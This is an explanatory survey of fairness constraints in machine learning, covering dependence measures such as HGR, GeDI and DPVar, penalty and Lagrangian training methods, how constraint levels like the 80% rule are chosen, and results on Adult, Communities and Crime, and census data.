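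A higher-order kernel also detects curved relationships, such as higher predictions for middle-aged people than for the young and the old. GeDI is then the sum of the absolute coefficients in a polynomial regression, and it depends on the units of x. Writing the share of Black residents as a percentage instead of a fraction divides the coefficient of x by 100 and that of x² by 10,000. GeDI values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same kernel and units. The kernel also lets researchers limit each coefficient separately, for example to allow a weak linear relationship but no curved one.

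GeDI responds only to changes in the average prediction. If predictions for older people have the same average as those for younger people but are more spread out, GeDI is 0 but HGR is not. Giuliani and colleagues argue that ignoring the spread is sometimes desirable, because a third variable may explain the difference. But when decisions depend on a cut-off, groups with similar average predictions can still receive very different decisions, as in the experiment on Adult by Han and colleagues described earlier.

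### DPVar and the share of variance

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* also targets average predictions, but without a list of functions chosen in advance. Its measure is

DPVar = variance, across values of A, of the average prediction at each value

where A is the protected attribute or a set of them. DPVar is 0 exactly when the average prediction is the same at every value of A. Like GeDI, it misses differences in spread.

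The averages are hard to estimate. Each of the four towns has a different share of Black residents, so its "average" is just its own prediction, and DPVar equals the entire variance of the predictions, 3.5. HGR has the same overfitting problem. The paper therefore trains a second neural network to predict the model's output from A and uses that network's predictions as the averages. To check the finished model, it fits this second network on one part of the held-out data and measures DPVar on another. An earlier method by Jiang and colleagues (2022) computes the averages on a grid of protected values, which would have about 3.6 trillion points for ten protected attributes with 18 values each.

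Komiyama and colleagues (2018) use a simpler version. They fit a linear regression of the predictions on the protected attributes and measure the share of the predictions' variance that the regression explains. In the four towns, it explains 2.45 of the total variance of 3.5, or 70%.

| Measure | Four towns | After moving predictions halfway to their average | Differences it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
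| Pearson correlation | 0.84 | 0.84 | curves, spread, scale |
| HGR, with unrestricted f and g | 1 | 1 | scale |
| GeDI, first order | 14 | 7 | curves, spread |
| DPVar, with averages on a straight line | 2.45 | 0.61 | curves, spread |
| Komiyama's share of variance | 70% | 70% | curves, spread, scale |

DPVar misses curved relationships in this table only because it is estimated with a straight line. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* tested how much this matters on artificial data with two useful features. The average of the first feature followed a curve as the protected attribute changed, while only the spread of the second feature changed. To reduce DPVar with the least loss of accuracy, a model should rely less on the first feature and keep using the second. One of the paper's two training methods for DPVar came close to the best possible trade-off.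 A penalty on the linear share of variance did not, because the first feature had no linear relationship with the attribute.

### Limits in linear models

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, θᵀx, where θ is the list of weights and x now stands for a person's features. It predicts the positive class when the score is at least 0. Logistic regression, the most common example, chooses the weights that make the true labels in the training data most probable.

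Researchers can't easily add a limit on the gap in positive predictions to this procedure. The gap stays constant while the weights change slightly, then jumps when someone's score crosses 0, so it rarely shows the algorithm which way to move. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, limit the covariance between the protected attribute z and the score instead:

−c ≤ average of (z − mean of z) × θᵀx ≤ c

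The covariance changes smoothly with the weights, and the training problem remains convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally the best. Lowering c makes the constraint stricter. The same limit works for support vector machines, another family of classifiers. The model uses z only during training, so it can make predictions without knowing anyone's sex or race. Zafar and colleagues also reverse the problem by capping the training loss and minimizing the covariance under that cap.

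The weakness of this method is that the covariance can be zero even when the two groups receive positive predictions at different rates. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) shows that with two groups, the covariance is proportional to the difference between their average scores. Suppose four people in one group score 3, −1, −1 and −1, and four in the other score −3, 1, 1 and 1. Both averages are 0, so the covariance is 0, but the model gives a positive prediction to 25% of the first group and 75% of the second.

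Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed the link between covariance and positive rates only in experiments. Their claim that equal positive rates imply a covariance near 0 in a large sample is not true in general. If half of one group scores 5 and half −1, while half of the other scores 1 and half −1, the positive rates are equal, but the average scores are 2 and 0, so the covariance is not 0.

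Khatti and colleagues replace the score with a smooth curve that rises steeply from 0 to 1 near the cut-off. If every person's value on the curve is within 0.02 of 0 or 1, and the groups' average values differ by at most 0.05, then their actual rates of positive predictions differ by at most about 0.07. The curve has to be steep for this to work. With an ordinary S-shaped curve, their models fell well short of the required fairness, and making the curve 50 times steeper largely fixed the problem. The drawback is that the training problem is no longer convex.

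For linear regression, Komiyama and colleagues limit the share of variance described above. The procedure has three steps:

1. Regress each feature on the protected attributes and keep only the residuals, which have no linear relationship with those attributes.
2. Predict the target with a linear model that uses the protected attributes and the residuals. The variance of its predictions is then the sum of a protected part and a residual part.
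3. Choose the weights with the smallest squared error for which the protected part is at most a share ε of the total variance.

With ε = 0, the model can use only the residuals. With ε = 0.1, the variance of the protected part can be at most one ninth the variance of the residual part. Unlike the covariance method, this one needs the protected attributes at prediction time to compute the residuals.

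### Penalties, and why they guarantee no particular level

Researchers train neural networks by gradient descent. They compute how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, move all the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeat this many times. The easiest way to include fairness is to add a penalty:

loss = L + λ × unfairness

where L is the ordinary prediction loss and λ is a fixed number. *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* does this with HGR, alternating between updates to the two adversarial networks and updates to the main one.

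*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* builds the fairness requirement into a neural network with DPVar. In each training round, the second network relearns the average prediction for each protected value, because these averages change as the main network changes. The main network then takes a step that reduces its prediction error, lowers predictions for people whose protected value has an above-average mean prediction, and raises them for the others.

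The weight λ sets how much additional error is allowed for a given reduction in unfairness, but it doesn't by itself determine how unfair the finished model will be. Suppose an unconstrained model has an HGR of 0.7, and reducing it to h adds (0.7 − h)² to the prediction loss. The total loss, including the penalty λh, is smallest at h = 0.7 − λ/2, so λ = 0.8 gives an HGR of 0.3. If the same reduction adds three times as much prediction loss on another dataset, the same λ gives an HGR of 0.57. Researchers who want an HGR of 0.3 on both datasets have to find a separate λ for each by trial and error.

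Sometimes no λ works. Suppose a network could end up as any of three models:

| | Prediction loss | HGR | Total with λ = 0.2 | Total with λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Model C | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Model B is the best choice if HGR must be at most 0.3. But it beats A only when λ is above 0.4, and it beats C only when λ is below about 0.27. No λ meets both conditions, so as λ rises, training switches from A directly to C.

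In real networks, gradient descent also may not find the model with the lowest total. On Law School, a dataset about law students, Khatti and colleagues found that a heavier penalty did not always make the model fairer. They attribute this to the training problem becoming harder as the penalty grows. When they used a constraint instead, unfairness fell steadily as they tightened it.

### Raising the penalty until the model meets the limit

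The Lagrangian dual method, which Fioretto and colleagues (2021) developed for neural networks, adjusts λ during training. Giuliani and Lombardi use it with the loss

L + λ × max(0, HGR − τ)

The penalty is 0 whenever HGR is at or below the constraint level τ, so making the network fairer than the limit requires does not lower the penalty further. This also solves the problem with the three models, because with τ = 0.3, model B has no penalty and a total of 0.42, which makes it the best choice for any λ above 0.4.

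The remaining task is to find a large enough λ. The method starts with a small value and updates it along with the network:

new λ = old λ + η × max(0, HGR − τ)

where η is a step size. While the model violates the constraint, λ keeps rising, and it rises faster when the violation is larger. When the model satisfies the constraint, λ stays where it is.

Here are three updates for the earlier example, in which reducing HGR from 0.7 to h adds (0.7 − h)² to the loss. The constraint level is 0.3 and η is 1.

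| Update | λ before | HGR at that λ | Violation | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

After the third update, HGR falls to 0.35. The violation halves with each update, and λ approaches 0.8, the value we had to find by trial and error with a fixed penalty. On the dataset where the same improvement in fairness reduces accuracy three times as much, λ would approach 2.4, and HGR would still approach 0.3.

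In the table, the network finishes training after each change to λ. In practice, Giuliani and Lombardi update λ alongside the network, using the Adam optimizer with a much smaller step size of 0.001. They also save time by starting each estimate of HGR from the polynomial coefficients of the previous one. They chose to update λ rather than fix it because this avoids a separate search for the right weight and makes results easier to compare.

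The dual method targets a specific constraint level but doesn't guarantee that the model will reach it. Training may end while λ is still rising, as in the example, or gradient descent may fail to find a good model. The limit also applies only to an estimate of HGR on the training data, which is why the Communities and Crime model described earlier could meet its limit in training but not on held-out communities.

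### Changing the labels or the outputs

Penalties need a model that researchers can train by gradient descent, which rules out decision trees, for example. Moving Targets, a method by Detassis, Lombardi and Milano (2021), works with any model because it changes the labels instead of the training algorithm. It first trains the model on the true labels. Then it alternates between two steps:

1. Find new labels that satisfy the fairness constraint while staying close to the true labels and to the model's current predictions.
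2. Retrain the model on the new labels.

Suppose 3, 5, 4 and 8 are now the true crime rates of the four towns, and the limit on first-order GeDI is 7. The closest labels that satisfy this limit are 4.05, 5.35, 3.65 and 6.95. They are higher than the true rates for the towns with fewer Black residents and lower for the others, which reduces the slope from 14 to 7. The model won't fit these labels perfectly, so its predictions may still have a slope above the limit, such as 9. The method then adjusts the labels again.

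GeDI suits this approach because a limit on it can be written as linear constraints on the labels, which standard optimization software can handle. Giuliani and colleagues used Moving Targets with neural networks and two kinds of tree-based models. The new labels always satisfy the constraint on the training data, but a model trained on them may not. One random forest, which averages many decision trees, met its limit of 20% of the original GeDI on the training rows of Adult, but its GeDI on held-out rows was 72% of the original. Repeated retraining is also slow, and this forest took about 80 times as long to train as the unconstrained one.

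Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs without retraining it, as when the researchers in the first example lowered the threshold for group B. But if each group has its own threshold, the protected attribute directly affects each decision. Zafar and colleagues want to avoid this because anti-discrimination laws in many countries prohibit it. Post-processing is also harder to apply when the protected attribute is a number. Lee and colleagues note that a well-known method for equalized odds by Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) works only with discrete groups.

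### How stable is constrained training?

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2025) compares four of the newer algorithms that can train neural networks under constraints. The networks predicted whether a person's income was above $50,000, using ACSIncome, a dataset drawn from the American Community Survey. The first experiment used data on 17,917 people from Oklahoma, with race recoded as white or non-white. The constraint allowed the average loss in the two groups to differ by at most 0.005.

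All four algorithms estimate the loss and the constraint from small random samples of the data:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) raises a multiplier while the model violates the constraint, much like the dual method above, and also penalizes the square of the constraint function.
- SSL-ALM is the same method with an added term that keeps the weights close to a running average of their earlier values.
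- Stochastic Switching Subgradient checks the constraint before each step. If the model satisfies it within a small tolerance, the step reduces the loss, and otherwise the step reduces the violation.
- Stochastic Ghost finds each step by solving small optimization problems on several samples, whose sizes vary at random.

The comparison method was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with and without a fairness penalty. The table shows averages and standard deviations on validation data over five 30-second runs with the selected settings. A model that gives everyone a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69.

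| Algorithm | Loss | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.406 ± 0.003 | 0.020 ± 0.004 |
| SGD with a penalty | 0.539 ± 0.026 | 0.004 ± 0.005 |
| ALM | 0.445 ± 0.011 | 0.007 ± 0.008 |
| SSL-ALM | 0.447 ± 0.012 | 0.007 ± 0.009 |
| Switching Subgradient | 0.567 ± 0.014 | 0.003 ± 0.003 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 0.475 ± 0.027 | 0.015 ± 0.015 |

Plain SGD was the most stable but violated the constraint the most. Kliachkin and colleagues judged the two Lagrangian methods the best compromise and found Stochastic Ghost the most erratic. Even the Lagrangian methods did not fully satisfy the constraint on the validation data, and their violations varied between runs by about as much as the average violation. None of the four algorithms has been proven to converge on a problem of this kind.

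Switching Subgradient had the smallest violation of the limit on the difference in loss between groups, but it did not make the model's decisions fairer. Its test accuracy and gap in positive predictions were close to those of plain SGD. Its predicted probabilities clustered near the middle, which makes the loss high for everyone and so similar in both groups, but most people can stay on the same side of the cut-off as under SGD. Limiting the difference in loss therefore does not ensure demographic parity.

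The results were very sensitive to the penalty's weight. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 increased the loss from 0.406 to 0.421 but did not reduce the violation. At a weight of 3, the violation fell to 0.004, but the loss rose to 0.539. At 4, the loss was 0.676, so the model had learned almost nothing.

A second experiment used data on people from Virginia, with marital status (five groups) as the protected attribute. A well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, although its model eventually violated the limit for divorced people on the test data. Kliachkin and colleagues conclude that constrained algorithms are less sensitive to their settings than penalties are. This is true of the Lagrangian methods, whose loss stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 across 12 combinations of settings in the Oklahoma experiment, but not of Switching Subgradient. Halving the size of the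 steps that reduce the violation lowered that algorithm's loss from 0.626 to 0.469 but raised the violation from 0 to 0.018.

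## How do researchers choose how strict the constraint is?

These training methods all need a constraint level, τ, or a penalty weight in its place, and researchers have no standard way to choose it. Some take a number from employment law, some require near-equality, and some set the limit at a fraction of the unfairness in the original data. Others train at many levels and plot all the results. A model that easily meets the limit under one convention can miss it by a wide margin under another.

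### The 80% rule

The 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. If one group's selection rate was below four fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies would generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. A firm that hired 50% of its male applicants would therefore need to hire at least 40% of its female applicants to meet the rule. The threshold was a rule of thumb rather than a definition of discrimination. A smaller difference could still count as adverse impact, and a larger one might not if it involved only a few people.

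Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, applied the rule to Adult. They required

women's rate of positive predictions ≥ κ × men's rate

where κ = 0.8 gives the 80% rule. The true labels are nowhere near this, since women's base rate is only 36% of men's. Goh and colleagues trained linear classifiers at a range of values of κ and compared the ratio they had asked for with the ratio on the test rows, averaging over 100 runs. They found κ a good guide to the ratio they would get. They could not say the same of the covariance limit that Zafar and colleagues use, which has no clear interpretation, and some of the ratios they reached with κ were out of reach for any covariance limit.

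The figure of 80% has since become a default. Padala and Gujar (2018), in *FNNC*, write that researchers typically use it when they limit the ratio between two groups' rates. But papers that cite the rule do not all impose the same constraint. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, compare each group with everyone in the data instead of with the most favoured group. Women make up about a third of Adult, so if m and f are the men's and women's rates, this version requires

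f ≥ 0.8 × (⅔m + ⅓f), which simplifies to f ≥ 0.73m

A model can therefore satisfy it while giving women positive predictions only 73% as often as men.

### Why 80% is not a correlation of 0.2

It is tempting to treat the 80% rule as a 20% limit on unfairness and to look for the equivalent limit on a correlation such as HGR. There isn't one. For yes-no predictions and two groups, the correlation is

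gap in rates × √(q(1 − q)) / √(P(1 − P))

where q is one group's share of the people and P is the overall rate of positive predictions. The correlation therefore depends on how common positive predictions are, and the ratio does not. Here are four invented models for a population in which a third of the people are women:

| Men's rate | Women's rate | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.02 |
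| 30% | 24% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0% | 0 | 0.13 |

The first three models only just pass the 80% rule, but their correlations vary by a factor of ten. A correlation limit of 0.2 would exclude the third model and allow the fourth, which never gives a woman a positive prediction. The ratio used in the 80% rule can't be computed for a numerical attribute such as age.

The ratio becomes unstable when positive predictions are rare. A model that gives positive predictions to 1% of men and 0.8% of women has a ratio of 0.8 and passes. If the women's rate falls to 0.4% on new data, the ratio drops to 0.4. Padala and Gujar prove that two models with almost identical scores can have arbitrarily different ratios. They bound how far demographic parity and equalized odds can drift between the training data and new data, but the same argument gives no bound for the ratio.

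### Near-zero limits

Other researchers want the groups to be as equal as possible and allow only a small tolerance. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues (2020), in *Pairwise Fairness for Ranking and Regression*, use a tolerance of 0.01. In one experiment on Communities and Crime, they train a model to rank high-crime communities above the rest. They measure how often it ranks a high-crime community above a low-crime one, separately for pairs in which the high-crime community has the larger share of Black residents and pairs in which it has the smaller share. These two rates may differ by at most 0.01.

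On the test communities, the difference was 0.04, compared with 0.18 for the unconstrained model. In a second experiment, which predicted the crime rate, the difference fell from 0.33 to 0.03. The constraint removed most of the difference in both experiments, but what remained was still three or four times the limit.

A limit of 0.01 was probably too small for this dataset. The test set is a quarter of the 1,994 communities and contains only about 150 high-crime ones, so chance could easily move either accuracy by more than 0.01. Results on the paper's other ranking tasks fit this explanation. The constrained models met the limit on simulated data with 5,000 queries, on 17,069 pairs of businesses and on 127,820 Wikipedia comments, but the difference was 0.10 on a search task with only 48 topics.

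### A fraction of the unfairness in the data

Giuliani and colleagues set their limit at 20% of the GeDI in the original labels. This is convenient because the limit changes with the units of the protected attribute, as GeDI does. The limit also sounds easy to interpret, as an 80% cut in GeDI.

With a yes-no protected attribute, the unconstrained models' GeDI was between 88% and 105% of the value in the data, so meeting the 20% limit meant cutting it by roughly 80%. With a numerical attribute, the unconstrained models' reported GeDI was much higher. It was 1.7 to 2.1 times the value in the data on Communities and Crime, where the attribute was the share of Black residents, and 3.4 to 4.1 times on Adult, where it was age. Reaching 20% in these cases meant cutting GeDI by 88% to 95%. Giuliani and colleagues call these limits "particularly demanding".

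They explain the high starting values by saying that unconstrained models add discrimination to what is already in the data.

The random forest in their tests on Adult does not fit this account. It got essentially every training label right, so its predictions should depend on age about as much as the labels do, yet its reported GeDI on those rows was 3.4 times the baseline. More likely, the baseline and the reported values come from different kernels. The limit refers to the first-order GeDI of the data, while the reported values for numerical attributes are fifth-order and so also capture curved relationships. Income rises with age and then falls, so the fifth-order value would be higher even for the true labels. On this reading, the neural network, at 4.1 times the baseline, amplified the dependence by about a fifth rather than fourfold. Either way, the limit was far stricter than "20%"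 suggests.

Berk and colleagues avoid this problem by setting each limit as a fraction of the unconstrained model's unfairness, so a limit of 20% always means cutting that unfairness by 80%.

### A number for each dataset

Giuliani and Lombardi choose a separate HGR limit for each dataset: 0.4 for the 2015 census table, 0.3 for Communities and Crime, and 0.2 for Adult. The protected attribute can explain at most HGR² of the variance in the predictions, so income can explain up to 16% of the variance in predicted child poverty, the share of white residents up to 9% of the variance in predicted crime, and age up to 4% of the variance in predicted income scores.

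The loosest limit is applied to the dataset where the protected attribute and the target are most alike, which seems sensible, but it means the three tests are not equally strict. The paper's results table gives no HGR for the unconstrained networks, so readers can't tell from it how far HGR had to fall to meet each limit.

### Sweeps and validation budgets

Researchers who test many levels of strictness don't have to justify any single level, but they still have to choose a range. This is particularly difficult when the levels are penalty weights, which have no common scale. In an experiment on artificial data, *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* uses 17 weights for every method, including zero, but the positive weights run from 0.001 to 100 for one method and from 0.01 to 10,000 for another.

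If the range of penalties is too narrow, the strictest results may reflect the largest penalty tried rather than the limits of the method. On Communities and Crime, the paper selects models by their validation error plus a multiple of DPVar. When that multiple was 10, this rule selected the largest available penalty in all five data splits for one of the paper's two methods and in three for the other. The paper warns readers to consider this when interpreting those comparisons.

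For its main benchmark of 21 other datasets, the paper turns the sweep into three fixed levels. It pools the DPVar values that all the methods reached on validation data, which are separate from both the training and test data. If d_min and d_max are the lowest and highest values, then

budget = d_min + s × (d_max − d_min)

where s is 0.25 for the tight budget, 0.50 for the middle one and 0.75 for the loose one. If DPVar runs from 0.02 to 0.42, for example, the budgets are 0.12, 0.22 and 0.32. For each method, the researchers pick the model with the lowest validation error among those within the budget, and only then look at the test data.

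This procedure prevents anyone from choosing a level because it makes a method look good on the test set. But the budgets depend on which methods are compared. Adding one that reaches a very low DPVar would make all three stricter. The "tight" budget is also milder than it sounds, because DPVar is a variance and shrinks with the square of the differences between average predictions. If the values run from 0 up to the unconstrained model's DPVar, the tight budget only requires those differences to halve. A limit of 20% on first-order GeDI would require them to fall by 80%, which reduces DPVar by 96%.

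### The same model under six limits

The invented 300-person example from the first section shows how much these conventions differ. The model gives positive predictions to 28% of group A and 8% of group B, whose true base rates are 30% and 10%. The table shows how much group B's rate would have to rise to meet each limit if group A's rate stayed at 28%.

| Limit | Lowest rate allowed for group B | Largest gap allowed |
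|---|---|---|
| Gap of at most 0.01 | 27% | 1 point |
| 20% of the gap in the labels | 24% | 4 points |
| 80% of group A's rate | 22.4% | 5.6 points |
| 80% of the overall rate | 20.4% | 7.6 points |
| 25% of the model's original DPVar | 18% | 10 points |
| HGR of at most 0.2 | 10.4% | 17.6 points |

An HGR limit of 0.3 would not constrain this model, because its HGR is already 0.23. Two papers could therefore both report that a fairness constraint lowered accuracy by one point, even though one constraint nearly equalized the groups and the other barely changed the model.

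### Why models miss the level on new data

Methods like the Lagrangian dual usually use the same rows to set both the model's weights and the multipliers that penalize violations (λ in the earlier examples). A flexible model can then meet the limit by fitting quirks of those rows.

Cotter and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting the training data in half. They used one half to set the model's weights and the other to set the multipliers. If the model meets the limit only on the first half, the second half still shows a violation, so the penalty keeps rising. The multipliers are less likely to overfit because there is only one for each constraint, whereas a neural network may have thousands of weights. The same reasoning applies to tuning a model's settings on validation data. For idealized versions of the method, they prove a bound on the difference between the violation on the second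 half and in the population. The bound depends on the number of constraints and rows but not on the model's complexity.

They tested simpler versions, without that guarantee, on four datasets. On Adult, they trained a neural network with 50 hidden units, more than the task needed, so that it would overfit. They applied their version of the 80% rule, with constraints for women, men, Black people and white people. On Communities and Crime, they trained a linear model to identify the 30% of communities with the most crime. They split the communities at the median share of Asian, Black, Hispanic and white residents in turn, which gave eight overlapping groups, and required that no group's false positive rate exceed the overall rate.

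The comparison method used all the training rows for both the weights and the multipliers. The table shows test results for two training algorithms, averaged over 100 runs. Algorithm 4 is close to the standard Lagrangian method, and algorithm 3 is a variant that also puts a weight on the prediction loss. The table gives the violation for the worst-affected group, and a negative value means the model met every constraint by some margin.

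| | Adult: error | Adult: violation | Communities: error | Communities: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 15.6% | 0.075 | 14.2% | 0.300 |
| Algorithm 3, shared data | 15.6% | 0.011 | 17.3% | 0.022 |
| Algorithm 3, split data | 16.9% | 0.005 | 19.9% | −0.008 |
| Algorithm 4, shared data | 15.6% | 0.013 | 18.1% | 0.001 |
| Algorithm 4, split data | 16.5% | 0.008 | 19.5% | −0.012 |

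All the constrained models met the constraint on the rows used to set their multipliers. On the test rows, splitting the data reduced the violation on both datasets but raised the error. On Adult with algorithm 3, the worst-affected group's rate of positive predictions rose from 1.1 to 0.5 percentage points below the required level, and the error rate rose by 1.3 points.

Part of that increase in error must come from fitting the weights on half as many rows. The split-data network had an error of 11.0% on the rows it was fitted to and 16.9% on the test rows, a much wider gap than the shared-data network's 13.2% and 15.6%. Training on all the rows with a slightly stricter limit might achieve the same fairness with a smaller increase in error.

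The negative violations for Communities and Crime are puzzling. The overall false positive rate is a weighted average of the rates in the two halves of each split, so at least one half must be at or above it, and the violation cannot be less than zero. The experiment may have allowed some slack beyond the constraint that the paper describes.

Splitting the data also reduced algorithm 3's violation on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, from 0.038 to 0.004. On a Google dataset of business listings, the violation was about 0.07 with or without splitting.

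These violations are also averages over random draws, because each final classifier is a random mixture of models saved during training. The constraint applies to that average and not to every model in the mixture. Goh and colleagues similarly needed random predictions for people near the cut-off to satisfy their constraints exactly on the training data, but they found that non-random predictions worked better in practice.

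### Has later work closed the gap?

Later results on these datasets suggest that models can still miss the fairness limit, at least for small samples. Narasimhan and colleagues used software from the same research group and missed their limit on Communities and Crime. In Giuliani and colleagues' experiments with numerical attributes, GeDI on held-out data was 51% to 113% of the baseline, while the limit was 20%. Some of those models had also missed the limit in training, but one neural network on Communities and Crime had a GeDI of 18% of the baseline in training and 92% on held-out communities.

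Giuliani and Lombardi had more success in 2025, when their networks met the limits on held-out data from the census table as well as Adult. On Communities and Crime, they exceeded the limit with all three HGR estimators they tried, and by the most with the adversarial networks (0.46 against a limit of 0.3). The number of rows seems to matter more than the age of the method. Adult has about 24 times as many rows as Communities and Crime, and the census table has 37 times as many.

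*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* chooses models according to their fairness on validation data, which excludes models that look fair only on the training data. This doesn't guarantee the same level of fairness on test data, because the validation set is also a finite sample and researchers use it to choose among many models.

### What a paper needs to report

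A constraint level is hard to interpret without knowing exactly which measure it applies to. For the 80% rule, readers need to know whether the comparison is with the most favoured group or with everyone. For GeDI they need the kernel and the units, and for HGR the estimator. If a paper states the limit as a fraction of another value, it should also give the absolute number.

Readers also need the value of the same measure for the true labels and for the unconstrained model. Without the unconstrained model's value, they can't tell whether the limit forced a large change or the model already met it. The results should show the level reached on held-out data, its spread over repeated runs, and the size of the smallest group, since a violation of 0.02 may be noise in a group of 100 communities but a real failure in a group of 10,000 people.

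Finally, a model's accuracy should be reported with the level of fairness it reached, not the level requested. On Communities and Crime, the shared-data and split-data versions of algorithm 3 had the same constraints and no violations in training. The shared-data version had the lower test error, 17.3% compared with 19.9%, but it broke the constraint on the test data.

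## What happened when one method was tested on Adult, Communities and Crime, and Census?

Giuliani and Lombardi (2025) applied one training method to all three datasets. Compared with unconstrained networks, R squared on held-out data fell from 0.69 to about 0.20 on the 2015 census table and from 0.52 to about 0.27 on Communities and Crime, while AUC on Adult fell from 0.91 to about 0.88. They were testing whether their polynomial estimate of HGR works as a penalty during training, not measuring how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. They compare accuracy between penalties but don't discuss these drops. Giuliani's doctoral thesis, *Detection and Enforcement of Non-Linear Correlations for Fair and Robust Machine Learning* (Giuliani, 2025), describes the same experiment in more detail.

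### The set-up

| | 2015 census table | Communities and Crime | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | share of children in poverty | violent crime rate | income above $50,000 |
| Protected attribute | income | share of white residents | age |
| HGR limit | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Score | R squared | R squared | AUC |
| Hidden layers | one, with 32 units | two, with 256 units each | two, with 32 units each |
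| Rows per training step | 2,048 | all | 2,048 |

For each dataset, they used five-fold cross-validation to compare an unconstrained network with networks trained under three different penalties. Every network trained for 500 steps, and the Lagrangian dual method adjusted the penalty's weight during training.

Giuliani computed the HGR between the target and every input column, then protected the most strongly related numerical column that he considered sensitive. This favors attributes that are hard to remove from the predictions, so the losses are probably larger than for a typical sensitive attribute. In *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features*, Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki predicted child poverty from the same census survey but protected the share of women. Their unconstrained network had an HGR of 0.21, so a limit of 0.4 would have had no effect.

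The protected attribute was probably one of the network's inputs. Giuliani picked it from the input columns, and his listed cleaning steps remove a tract's overall poverty rate but not its income. If it was an input, the networks require a person's age or a tract's income to make a prediction. This may have made the losses smaller, because a network given income can cancel out the part of the other columns that reflects it. Deleting the income column would not have met the limit, since the inputs also include income per person and the survey's margins of error for income, which are closely related to it.

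Giuliani chose the number of layers and training steps by cross-validation without a fairness constraint, then used the same settings for the constrained networks. This may have slightly favored the unconstrained models, since the constrained networks might have lost less accuracy with settings tuned for them.

### The results

Two of the penalties use Giuliani and Lombardi's polynomial estimates of HGR. One transforms both variables (HGR-KB in the paper) and the other transforms one variable at a time (HGR-SK). The third uses Grari and colleagues' adversarial networks (HGR-NN). The table gives averages over the five folds, with standard deviations for the held-out results.

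| Dataset and penalty | Score, training | Score, held-out | HGR, training | HGR, held-out | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Census (R squared, limit 0.4)** | | | | | |
| None | 0.70 | 0.69 ± 0.00 | not given | not given | 32 |
| Both variables | 0.21 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 70 |
| One variable | 0.23 | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 38 |
| Adversarial | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 ± 0.04 | 88 |
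| **Communities (R squared, limit 0.3)** | | | | | |
| None | 1.00 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | not given | not given | 6 |
| Both variables | 0.74 | 0.27 ± 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 ± 0.07 | 39 |
| One variable | 0.74 | 0.27 ± 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 12 |
| Adversarial | 0.72 | 0.28 ± 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.46 ± 0.07 | 60 |
| **Adult (AUC, limit 0.2)** | | | | | |
| None | 0.92 | 0.91 ± 0.00 | not given | not given | 15 |
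| Both variables | 0.88 | 0.88 ± 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 57 |
| One variable | 0.88 | 0.87 ± 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 22 |
| Adversarial | 0.88 | 0.88 ± 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.20 ± 0.00 | 73 |

The constrained networks lost about 70% of their R squared on the census table and nearly half on Communities and Crime. On Adult, the amount by which their AUC exceeded 0.5 fell by 7% to 10%, but this drop isn't comparable with the other two.

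On the census table, the networks ended up somewhat fairer than required, with an HGR of about 0.36 against a limit of 0.4. This may be because each training step estimates HGR on only 2,048 tracts. In some of those samples, HGR will exceed 0.4 even when it doesn't in the full dataset, and the penalty then pushes it down further. R squared fell to 0.20 in these networks, and would probably have fallen a little less at an HGR of exactly 0.4.

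### How much did HGR have to fall?

Giuliani plots the unconstrained networks' HGR during training but gives no numbers. He does show that the HGR between the protected attribute and the true labels is about 0.8 on the census table, 0.7 on Communities and Crime, and 0.3 on Adult. He set the limits by hand after looking at these relationships, partly to test different levels of strictness.

The limits are therefore about half of the labels' HGR on Census, slightly less than half on Communities and Crime, and about two thirds on Adult. Adult has the lowest limit but needed the smallest percentage reduction from its labels' HGR.

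On Communities and Crime, the unconstrained network's training R squared was 1.00, so its predictions were almost identical to the labels and must have had nearly the same HGR, about 0.7. The constraint cut this by more than half. We can't estimate the unconstrained HGR this way for the other two datasets, where the predictions differ more from the labels. Predictions can follow the protected attribute more closely than the labels do, because they leave out much of the labels' random variation.

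### Why the networks missed the limit on Communities and Crime

The networks exceeded the limit by 0.06 to 0.16 on the held-out communities, and overfitting is the obvious explanation. The network has more than 65,000 weights between its two hidden layers alone and was trained on only about 1,600 communities. The penalties reduced overfitting, but R squared was still above 0.7 in training and below 0.3 on held-out data.

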